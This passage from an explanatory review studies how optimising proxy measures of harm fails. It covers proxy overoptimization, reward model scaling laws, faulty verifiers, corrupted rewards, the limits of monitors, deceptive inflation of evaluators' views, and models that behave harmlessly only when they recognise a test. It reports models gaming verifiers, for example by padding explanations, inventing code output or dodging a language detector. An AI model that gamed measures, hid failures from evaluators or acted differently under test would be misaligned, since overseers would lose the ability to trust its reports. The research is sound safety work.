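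"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. People care about the total of four values: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being. No value can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the values start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18. A system that uses only advertising revenue and quality of engagement as a proxy, and maximises those two, ends with 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1. On the way it might pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which gives the highest possible total, 20. A developer who examined the system at that point would conclude that the proxy worked.

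The theorem does not prove that people end up worse off. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* explores when they do, using an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True utility is highest at x = y = 3.32, where it is 6.64. Suppose the proxy counts only happiness and the world starts at x = y = 3. The table shows one path that optimisation could take.

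| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first some of the resource is unused, so happiness rises without reducing beauty. After that, each gain in happiness reduces beauty by more than the last, and the final gain of 0.08 reduces it by a whole unit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a general condition, which Neth calls Compactness, for such losses. Ignoring the features' lowest possible values, the set of states that respect the resource limit and reach a given level of true utility must be closed and bounded, whatever the level. Roughly, a system can't keep moving in any direction without running out of the resource or falling below that level. They proved that the condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy must push true utility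 below any chosen level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough.

Neth has two objections to that proviso. First, if the world in his example starts at x = y = 2, with a total of 4, Compactness holds but optimisation still raises the total to 4.25, because beauty can't fall far enough to lower it. Second, the condition excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. Replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1, leaves the ranking of states unchanged, so optimisation ends in the same bad state, yet Compactness no longer holds. The second objection matters for harm because developers often express harm as a share of replies, which can't exceed 100%.

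He suggests two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every state with the highest true utility, some omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never reaches the best state, so the regret is above zero. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, and the regret is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39. Actual Balance holds from x = y = 3, where the loss is 1.75, but not from x = y = 2.

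Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the theorem already shows that the omitted feature ends at its minimum. But it gives developers a specific question to consider before training. Flags, for example, do not measure whether users get the information they need, so a developer could ask whether an assistant that never gave anyone such information would do more harm than the present one. If it would, and if avoiding flags does compete with informing people, the developer should not minimise flags.

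These results describe where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there. Neth notes that a result about the short run would need stronger assumptions about the path that optimisation takes.

### Learned scores

The losses in these models follow from assumptions about resources. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how true quality changes when language models optimise a learned score. The score comes from a *reward model*, which developers train on people's past choices to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements to track quality throughout training would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised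 GPT-3-type language models against each proxy.

They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies to each prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed these curves:

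best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 replies per prompt, and returns to its starting value at d = 4, which takes about 24 million replies per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

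Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Optimising a language model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion produced smaller gains but no more overoptimisation. A penalty on KL divergence did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model. It only made training stop earlier on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues suspected this result was sensitive to their settings.

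They attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher well after extra length stops helping. Selection on simple noise can't explain the fall, because under their formula it never turns improvement into decline.

The experiment leaves out some ways a measure can fail. The gold model was itself a reward model, so the results don't capture differences between what labellers choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues also considered their language models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and cautioned against extrapolating to stronger ones.

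Later research has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on human choices without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, though a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. Correcting for length did not remove the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore can't use their curves to work out how many human judgements would make a given amount of optimisation safe.

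*Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as optimising a correlated proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speed is correlated with shorter commutes under typical human driving, but a policy that optimised average speed earned less true reward than the human drivers.

Given the earlier guarantee for correlated proxies, one safeguard is to penalise D instead of KL divergence. D is the sum of each behaviour's squared change in share divided by its old share. In the heavy-tailed example, where a once-in-a-trillion reply becomes a once-in-a-thousand reply, the KL divergence is 0.02 but D is about a million. A limit on D would rule out this policy, which a limit on KL divergence would probably allow.

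Learned scores also tend to credit steps towards a goal as if they were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with a system that waits in a neutral state, passes through an unpleasant intermediate step worth −1, and then reaches a goal worth a large amount. Suppose the wait lasts 30 steps on average and the goal is worth 20. Repeating this cycle earns (20 − 1)/32, or about 0.6 per step. If the learned score gives the intermediate step +1 instead of −1, the cycle scores (20 + 1)/32, or about 0.66 per step, but staying at the intermediate step scores 1 per step. A system that maximises the learned score therefore stays there for ever and earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

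They prove that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices produces this failure if people choose according to what they expect to happen next. For example, people who compare chat replies might favour clarifying questions because good advice usually follows them. Training on a reward learned from those choices could produce an assistant that keeps asking questions and never gives the advice.

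### The kind of error matters more than the rate

In 2026, two groups of researchers trained language models on measures with known faults. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) used sums with decimals and a program, called a *verifier*, that marks each answer right or wrong. With a correct verifier, the two main models improved from about 20% of answers right to 90%. The researchers then introduced faults into the verifier one at a time.

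| Fault in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Accepts answers that are close to right | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

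Accepting a wrong answer, which is like missing a harmful reply, was the kind of fault that did lasting damage. This agrees with the earlier result that a policy's regret depends mainly on how far the measure understates harm. The two keywords had different effects because different behaviour went with them. A model can write "Certainly" and then do the sum properly, but models rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code and made up its output.

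One verifier wrongly rejected nearly every right answer because it rejected all answers in English. Two models still learned to do the sums, after one switched to Chinese and the other got its answers past the language detector by inserting repeated words.

The verifier's initial error rate was a poor guide to how well the trained models did. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it did worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided fault pushed the models towards answers consistently too high or too low. Using a correct verifier at every tenth step mostly repaired the runs that had stalled, but the run that collapsed needed one at every second step.

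In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to judging the quality of text. A language model had to explain why a security rule allowed or blocked a request by citing some of the request's ten features. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, a program could calculate exactly which features determined each decision. The true score, which falls if an explanation cites irrelevant features or omits relevant ones, was 0.731 before this stage of training. Where the table shows two results, they come from separate runs.

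| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Applies an outdated version of the rules | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Asks a language model which features the explanation cites | 0.865 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 5% | 0.821 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Ignores irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 15% | 0.678 and 0.648 |
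| Checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |

The last verifier in the table gave its first trained model a score of 0.940, when the true score was 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three determined the decision. The outdated rules gave final scores that were 0.31 and 0.38 too low, but this did no detectable damage because they still ranked explanations in nearly the right order.

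Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues estimated how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and whether it scored too high or too low on average. For the same amount of misranking that reached training, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, with a wide margin of error. The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The damage from the verifier that encouraged padding was about 0.22 in the original runs but between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten later ones, and five planned attempts to explain the difference failed.

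The two experiments gave different results for random error. Noise only slowed learning in the first, but in the second, misreading 15% of features left the models worse than before training. With ten features, that rate corrupts about 80% of explanations, which may explain some of the difference. Neither experiment used a model with more than about 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to the largest systems.

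### Errors that are harmless or helpful

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable system tends to cause a catastrophe if it pursues any fixed objective about outcomes, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. This goes further than Cross and colleagues' finding that catastrophic proxies exist. Under the conditions of the argument, simple or random behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from competence. The paper also proves that limiting a system's capability by the right amount both avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

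At the levels of optimisation that developers use now, an error may do no harm at all. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse *policy gradient* training, which gradually makes high-scoring replies more likely. In the simplest case, the push on each reply is

push = probability of the reply × (its score − the average score)

A wrong score for a reply that the assistant almost never gives has little effect. A wrong score below the average is also usually harmless, because training makes that reply rarer.

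Some errors in the measure help training. Suppose a parent asks about a painkiller overdose, and the assistant gives an excellent answer with probability 0.01, a polite refusal with probability 0.30, and a bad answer otherwise. Their true scores are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.44. The push towards each answer is its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average, which is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent answer and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the refusal. Training therefore concentrates on refusals and may take a very long time to move on to the excellent answer. If the measure wrongly scores refusals at −1, the average becomes −0.98. The push is then about 0.02 for the excellent answer and slightly negative for the refusal, so training goes straight to the excellent answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer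 is rare enough at the start.

They found a similar effect in practice. When a language model had to satisfy two constraints, one much easier than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while giving credit only for satisfying both could lead it to learn both. This did not happen every time, and when the constraints were about equally hard, either method tended to work.

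This is a good argument against treating every error as harmful, but a developer can rely on it only to a limited extent. The proofs cover a single prompt and a simplified model. Their limit on the effect of errors in rare replies weakens exponentially as training continues, so an error that was harmless in a short run may matter in a long one. It is also hard to predict which errors will help. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models and adjusted the usual accuracy score to ignore errors that are harmless under their theory. The adjusted score usually predicted the improvement in quality better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

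### Limiting the optimisation

A developer can also limit how hard the system optimises, which keeps its behaviour closer to cases where someone has checked the measure. A *quantilizer* does this by picking at random from the best-scoring share q of the replies a trusted base policy might give, keeping their relative probabilities. If q is 10%, no reply becomes more than ten times as likely as under the base policy. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times the base policy's, however wrong the measure is.

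The quantilizer's tenfold limit is valuable against rare disasters. If the base policy causes a disaster in one in a billion replies, the quantilizer causes one in at most one in 100 million. The limit is a much weaker protection against common harms, since 20,000 harmful replies per million could become 200,000. Best-of-n sampling with n = 10 has the same limit, because a reply can be chosen only if it is among the ten sampled.

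Knowing how well the measure tracks harm under the base policy allows a tighter limit. For a quantilizer, D is 1/q − 1. The next table applies the guarantee for correlated proxies, assuming a correlation of 0.8 and scores that follow a bell curve. Improvements are in standard deviations, and higher scores mean less harm.

| Share of replies that the quantilizer picks from | Improvement in the score | Guaranteed true improvement |
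|---|---|---|
| Best 50% | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Best 30% | 1.16 | 0.33 |
| Best 20% | 1.40 | 0.26 |
| Best 10% | 1.75 | −0.06 |
| Best 1% | 2.67 | −3.62 |

The score improves with every step down the table, but the guarantee is strongest near 30% and is gone by 10%. The guarantees describe worst cases, and the true result would often be better. They also depend on the base policy. If a developer applies a quantilizer to each release and uses the result as the base for the next, three rounds at 10% could make a reply 1,000 times as likely as it was under the original base policy.

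Another approach is to replace the measure as the system changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model on fresh judgements at k equally spaced points would add β × d × log k to the final gold score, if α and β stayed the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing which features the proxy includes as optimisation proceeds. Neth replies that someone would then have to measure every feature and how much it matters, and that people use proxies because they can't do this.

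He prefers the simpler rule of optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things start to get worse, and then looking for a better proxy. This rule requires a way to tell when things are getting worse. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because they had a gold score for every stage of optimisation, but a developer who has only the flag count would see it fall both before and after the peak.

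## Why a measure's own readings cannot reveal its errors

An error large enough to matter often leaves no trace in a developer's logs, even when they contain millions of replies with a verdict on each. If two accounts of which replies are harmful predict exactly the same readings, no number of readings can be evidence for one over the other. A developer whose flag count keeps falling may therefore be unable to find the turning point by studying the flags more closely.

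Take the parent who asks the assistant about a painkiller overdose. Suppose the assistant gives one of two replies, mildly worded advice or a clarifying question, and the classifier flags neither. On the first account, the advice is harmful and the question is harmless. On the second, the question is harmful because it delays a call for an ambulance, and the advice is harmless. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the readings on someone who is unsure which account is true:

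odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(readings | first account) / P(readings | second account)

Both accounts predict no flags, so the fraction is 1. Someone who starts out thinking the first account is three times as likely as the second will still think so after a million unflagged replies.

The developer still has to choose a policy. If the assistant gives the advice in a fraction *a* of these conversations, it does harm in a fraction *a* of them on the first account and 1 − *a* on the second. At least one of these fractions is a half or more, so the best the developer can guarantee is that the assistant does harm in no more than half of the conversations.

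The medical trials described earlier had a similar gap, since their recovery rates were consistent with any share of harmed patients from 0 to 20%. But the researchers at least saw who recovered, while a developer who has only flags does not even see which outcomes occurred.

### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a general result of this kind. In their model, a system moves between a finite number of states. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, but the system receives an observed reward

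R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

where C_s is a *corruption function* that can differ from state to state. It might leave the reward unchanged in most states and turn every reward into 1 in a state where a sensor fails. For the assistant, a state would be a conversation with its latest reply, and a high reward would mean little harm.

If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function cancels the reversal. The observed rewards are the same in both worlds, so the system behaves the same way in both. If it earns a true total of G over t steps in the first world, it earns t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the first world. The highest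 total in the mirror world is then t − m, and the regrets are

first world: M − G

mirror world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The policy's regrets in the two worlds add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that. For example, if M is 90 and m is 10 over 100 steps, a policy that earns 70 has a regret of 20 in the first world and 60 in the mirror world.

Everitt and colleagues say that the result is not surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. The result is useful because it shows that anyone who offers a guarantee must state which connection they assume. For instance, the 2e limit on regret assumes that the measure is never wrong by more than e. Everitt and colleagues considered a similar assumption about individual states but did not use it, because all their motivating examples violate it.

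They assume instead that only a few states are corrupt, but even this does not rule out large losses. They construct cases with 100 states, at most two of them corrupt, in which a system can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 at every step, although it can reach any state and many states have high rewards. A system can lose just as much if it treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward and does not try to maximise it. Such a system can work out which state is probably best, but it cannot learn that this state is corrupt.

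Information about a state from somewhere else helps to reveal errors. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. If a system observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, it can rule out only that the true rewards are 1 and 0, because both states would then be corrupt. Now suppose the system can observe both states' rewards from each state. If it observes 0 for the first and 1 for the second from both places, those must be the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

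More generally, the system can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where at most q states are corrupt. With q = 2, five observations are enough, because at least three are correct and agree with each other. A safe state might be a laboratory where a person carefully evaluates what the system has done elsewhere.

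This kind of cross-checking works for faults that depend on where the system is when it makes an observation, such as a broken sensor. But a classifier that overlooks mildly worded bad advice makes the same mistake wherever it reads the reply. Everitt and colleagues intended the result for sensor faults, and they suggest that evaluators' misjudgements need different assumptions.

Their experiment shows how similar the readings of a good and a bad policy can be. A program moved around a grid of 25 squares. Four squares had a true reward of 0.9, and another had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The table gives averages over 100 runs of a million steps each.

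| Program | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard method that seeks the highest observed reward | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| A quantilizer that picks at random among squares with an observed reward of at least 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The quantilizer received about 80 times as much true reward but slightly less observed reward. It did well because good squares outnumbered the corrupt one. With only one good square, the quantilizer's true reward fell to between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the threshold.

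### Accepted errors

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the rewards come from a verifier that accepts or rejects each response. An *accepted error* is an incorrect response that the verifier accepts. The equivalent for the chat assistant is a harmful reply that the classifier does not flag.

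The analysis assumes that the verifier has no false negatives, which here means that it accepts every correct response. A harm classifier would meet this condition only if it never flagged a harmless reply, and none of the classifiers and judges described earlier is that good. Under this assumption, every response is correct, wrong but accepted, or wrong and rejected. If p is the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). Training raises p whether or not q also rises. If p rises from 80% to 90% while q rises from 10% to 30%, correct responses fall from 72% to 63%.

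Moya and colleagues derive the condition for q to grow. Let g, w and n be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Each gradient points towards the change in the model that would make those responses more likely fastest. In an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps, q grows exactly when

(w − g) · (g − n) + q × |w − g|² > 0

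The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the gradients stay the same, so accepted errors tend to make further accepted errors more likely.

One test of this used an artificial task with eight prompts, each with 48 possible responses, 16 of each of three kinds. The verifier initially accepted two-thirds of what the model produced. The first term began at −1 and the second at 4q, so under the theory, q should grow at the start only if it was above 25%.

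| Starting value of q | Sum of the two terms at the start | Share of correct responses during training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | Rose |
| 30% | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | +1.0 | Fell |

The verifier's acceptance rate rose in all three cases. A small neural network trained on the same kind of task showed the same pattern.

### Limits of the training record

Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot reliably detect whether any accepted responses are wrong, even if it analyses the whole training record, including every prompt, response, verdict and version of the model. They compare a case in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are wrong. In both cases, training starts from the same model, samples the same responses, receives the same verdicts and makes the same updates, so the two records are identical. A monitor that raises an alarm in 90% of runs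 when some accepted responses are wrong therefore also raises one in 90% of runs when all of them are correct.

Telling the monitor that errors exist does not help. For any account on which the model produces both correct responses and accepted errors, swapping the two labels gives another account that fits the record equally well. If the monitor judges a particular accepted response to be correct, it is right on one account and wrong on the other, so its chance of error is a half or more on at least one of them.

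The same swap rules out any guarantee of *selective control*, which means reducing accepted errors without reducing correct responses. Any adjustment that makes accepted errors rarer under one account makes correct responses rarer under the other. This limitation also applies to a penalty on KL divergence from a reference policy, which limits the size of a change in behaviour but not its direction. If the divergence is K, the share of accepted errors can differ from the reference policy's by at most √(K/2), or 10 percentage points when K is 0.02.

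Moya and colleagues illustrated the point with a different penalty, on the size of the reward gradient. They recorded how often training achieved selective control on each of two opposite accounts. Without the penalty, training always succeeded on the first account and never on the second. With the strongest penalty, it never succeeded on the first and succeeded less than a quarter of the time on the second. It never succeeded on both at once.

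These proofs concern guarantees that must hold on every account compatible with the verdicts, so a particular monitor may still work well on a particular task. A doctor who reads the assistant's logs and recognises a dangerous dose can rule out the accounts on which that reply is harmless, but that knowledge comes from medicine rather than from the classifier's verdicts. The limits also hold if the verifier sometimes rejects correct responses, because dropping the assumption of no false negatives only adds accounts that fit the verdicts.

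### A correction built from audits

Moya and colleagues then add information from audits, which reveal whether selected accepted responses are actually correct. Their corrected training changes the model in the direction

g_R − λ × P(∇p_H)

Here g_R is the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and ∇p_H is the direction that most quickly raises the probability of the accepted errors that the audits have found. The number λ sets the strength of the correction. P removes any part of ∇p_H that lies along g_R, so the correction does not change how fast the acceptance rate is growing at that moment. Since every accepted response is either correct or an accepted error, any reduction in accepted errors from the correction is matched by an equal increase in correct responses. For example, if ordinary training would raise accepted errors by 2 percentage points and correct responses by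 1, a correction that shifts 4 points from the former to the latter lowers accepted errors by 2 and raises correct responses by 5, so the acceptance rate still rises by 3 points.

The theorem assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model produces. It also gives a limit on q at time t:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) × q(0) + (D / 4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

D caps how strongly the verifier's rewards push the model towards accepted errors, and κ is the correction's smallest effect during training, relative to q. If q starts at 30%, with D = 0.4 and λκ = 1, the upper limit on q falls from 30% towards 10%.

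The assumption of no false negatives matters much more here than it did for the limits on monitors. If the verifier rejects some correct responses, training can make those rarer, and correct responses overall may become less common even while accepted errors decline. For the assistant, training could remove harmless replies that the classifier wrongly flags, such as explanations of why a slur is offensive.

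In the artificial tasks, the correction increased correct responses and reduced accepted errors throughout the recorded period. A version without P initially reduced both correct responses and accepted errors. The researchers also varied the share of responses they audited from none to all. Accepted errors became more common without audits, and auditing more responses left fewer accepted errors at the end.

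The last experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. A response was correct only if every digit was right, but the verifier checked only the last two, and each prompt included a wrong answer that would pass. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that the verifier accepted and 40% responses that it rejected. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, repeating the experiment with five random seeds.

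When trained on the verifier alone, the model passed 99.4% of the verifier's checks on test prompts but answered only 2.2% of the prompts correctly. It answered 97.2% correctly with audits of every accepted response, and 95.2% with audits of a random quarter of them.

This is strong evidence that audits can provide information that the verifier's readings lack, but the conditions were favourable. The model was small, the researchers had planted the fault, and the audits were always right because the task has a definite answer. Audits of harm rely on judgement, and Moya and colleagues note that inaccurate labels can weaken the correction. Auditing a quarter of the assistant's replies would also mean checking nearly 250,000 a month, although the number a developer needs to audit depends on how it samples them.

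### When the system affects what evaluators see

A causal diagram helps to explain how a policy can lower a reading without lowering harm. An arrow from one quantity to another means that changing the first can change the second. The developer hopes that the policy affects the reading along one path:

policy → harm → reading

But there is usually another:

policy → how visible the harm is → reading

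Training a system to lower a measure's reading favours any change that lowers it, whether the system does less harm or the measure detects less of it. Leaving false alarms aside, 20,000 harmful replies and a detection rate of 50% produce 10,000 flags. Halving the number of harmful replies reduces the flags to 5,000, and so does halving the detection rate. Complaints can also fall without any reduction in harm, because an assistant that makes users more confident in its bad advice will probably receive fewer of them.

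Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed training on the choices of people who see only part of what happens. An evaluator compares two sequences of events but sees only observations of each, such as a log file. From the observations o, the evaluator forms a belief B(s′ | o) about which sequence s′ took place. If G is the true value of a sequence, the apparent value of a sequence s that produces observations o is

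G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

where the sum runs over every sequence the evaluator considers possible. Training on the evaluator's choices favours the policy with the highest average apparent value.

Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a policy's results, counting underestimates as zero, and let E⁻ be the average underestimate, calculated in the same way. Then

average apparent value = average true value + E⁺ − E⁻

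Suppose one policy has the highest apparent value, another has the highest true value, and no policy has both. The first policy then has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the second, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either its E⁺ is higher (which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*), its E⁻ is lower (*overjustification*), or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It does not require the system to intend to deceive anyone.

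Consider two examples in which an assistant installs software and an evaluator reads the log. In the first, the assistant can keep error messages out of the log, so an evaluator who sees no message does not know whether an installation failed or was never attempted. If the evaluator is too trusting and usually assumes that the assistant never tried, a hidden failure looks better than a reported one, and the assistant learns in training to hide failures. This is called deceptive inflation. In the second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the evaluator is too suspicious of silence, the assistant learns to produce long logs that the evaluator would rather not read, which is called overjustification.

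Lang and colleagues also find that a developer who models the evaluator's beliefs correctly can't always learn the evaluator's true values from its choices. Suppose the evaluator sees that an installation succeeded and thinks it equally likely that the assistant was or was not suppressing error messages. The average value is 10 whether the evaluator values both cases at 10 or values them at 0 and 20, so its choices are the same and no number of comparisons will reveal which values are correct. In other cases, including the example with long logs, the choices determine the true values up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

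In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the evaluator's choices would not be enough to identify the best policy.

Their model assumes that observations depend only on the state of the world, so it leaves out the most direct kind of influence. For example, a system that manages someone's savings could falsely tell that person the savings are growing. Everitt and colleagues likewise assume fixed corruption functions, and Moya and colleagues assume a fixed verifier. If the system could alter the measurement itself, more accounts would fit the same readings, so guarantees could only become harder to obtain.

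### Behaviour under test

A developer can face the same ambiguity when testing a finished system. Researchers have found that some recent language models behave differently when they recognise a test. Good test results could therefore mean that the assistant is harmless everywhere, or that it is harmless only when it recognises a test.

Suppose an assistant does harm in a share h of ordinary conversations, but recognises a share r of the test prompts as tests and behaves harmlessly on those. The measured harm rate will then be about (1 − r) × h. If h is 2% and r is 90%, that is 0.2%. A larger test of the same kind would only estimate the 0.2% more precisely. The developer could correct the figure by dividing it by 1 − r, but cannot work out r from the test results.

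A reading can also depend heavily on how the tester scores doubtful cases. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks in a capability test, but cheats on 20 of those 60. Its success rate is 60% if the tester counts the cheating as success, 40% if the tester counts it as failure, and 50% if the tester leaves those 20 tasks out. A developer makes the same kind of choice when deciding how to count a reply that the classifier could not assess. Someone who sees only the final figure cannot tell which choice the developer made.

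## Testing whether a score measures harm at all

A developer cannot find the errors in a harm score by looking at its values alone, but can test the score against other data. In what psychologists call *construct validation*, the developer writes down what harm means, predicts what else should be true if the score measures it, and collects data that could prove those predictions wrong.

For medical questions, the chat assistant's developer might define a harmful reply as one that leaves the user worse off a month later than a competent pharmacist's answer would have. The table lists five kinds of prediction that follow if flags measure harm in this sense.

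| Kind of evidence | What to expect if flags measure harm | A result that would count against the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The classifier can flag every sort of reply that the definition covers | It never flags refusals, although refusing a worried parent can be harmful |
| Convergent | Versions of the assistant with more flags also do worse on other measures of harm | Doctors rank ten versions by harm, and their order is unrelated to the flags |
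| Discriminant | Flags do not simply follow something other than harm | Flags rise whenever users mention drugs, whatever the assistant replies |
| Predictive | Users who receive flagged replies are worse off a month later more often than other users | Both groups fare equally well |
| Equal functioning across groups | Equally harmful replies are equally likely to get a flag | Bad advice in Spanish gets half as many flags as the same advice in English |

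### Collecting the evidence

A developer can check content before collecting any data, by comparing the definition of harm with what the classifier can detect. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the model capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliability. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself, so even perfect scores on these benchmarks would give no information about either ability.

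Convergent evidence is harder to interpret, because two measures can agree even if neither measures harm. In 1959 the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several constructs, each by several methods. For example, a language model could rate twenty versions of the assistant for harm and for rudeness, while interviewers ask users about both. If the model's harm ratings correlate 0.7 with users' reports of harm and 0.3 with its own rudeness ratings, they probably reflect harm. If the correlations are reversed, the model's harm ratings probably reflect how it rates replies in general, for example by their tone.

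Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this reasoning to 53 AI models and 56 benchmarks. They set aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then calculated the correlation between the model rankings for each remaining pair. The correlation is 1 if two benchmarks give the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Benchmarks for the same safety concept were often only weakly correlated, and for refusal, bias and unsafe content detection the correlations were frequently close to zero or negative.

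Desai and colleagues found that scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. When they distinguished only between language-model judges and all other scoring, a shared concept had no detectable effect. When they also separated multiple-choice questions from exact-match answers, both factors mattered, but scoring format had about twice the effect. Agreement between two language-model judges is therefore weak evidence that either measures harm. Weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad, since two benchmarks may define bias differently and each measure its own version well.

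A developer can check whether two scores correlate only because they share a method by changing the method for one of them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared AgentHarm, which records how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes, with a test of whether models comply with disguised harmful requests. The scores correlated at 0.72 across 19 models after adjustment for general knowledge. Both tests used OpenAI graders, but replacing AgentHarm's score with a refusal rate judged by Google's Gemini lowered the correlation only to 0.67. This is good convergent evidence about compliance with harmful requests, although the small sample leaves a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97.

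A cheap discriminant test is to score something that clearly lacks the attribute. R-Judge is a benchmark that asks AI models to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, which is another name for sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

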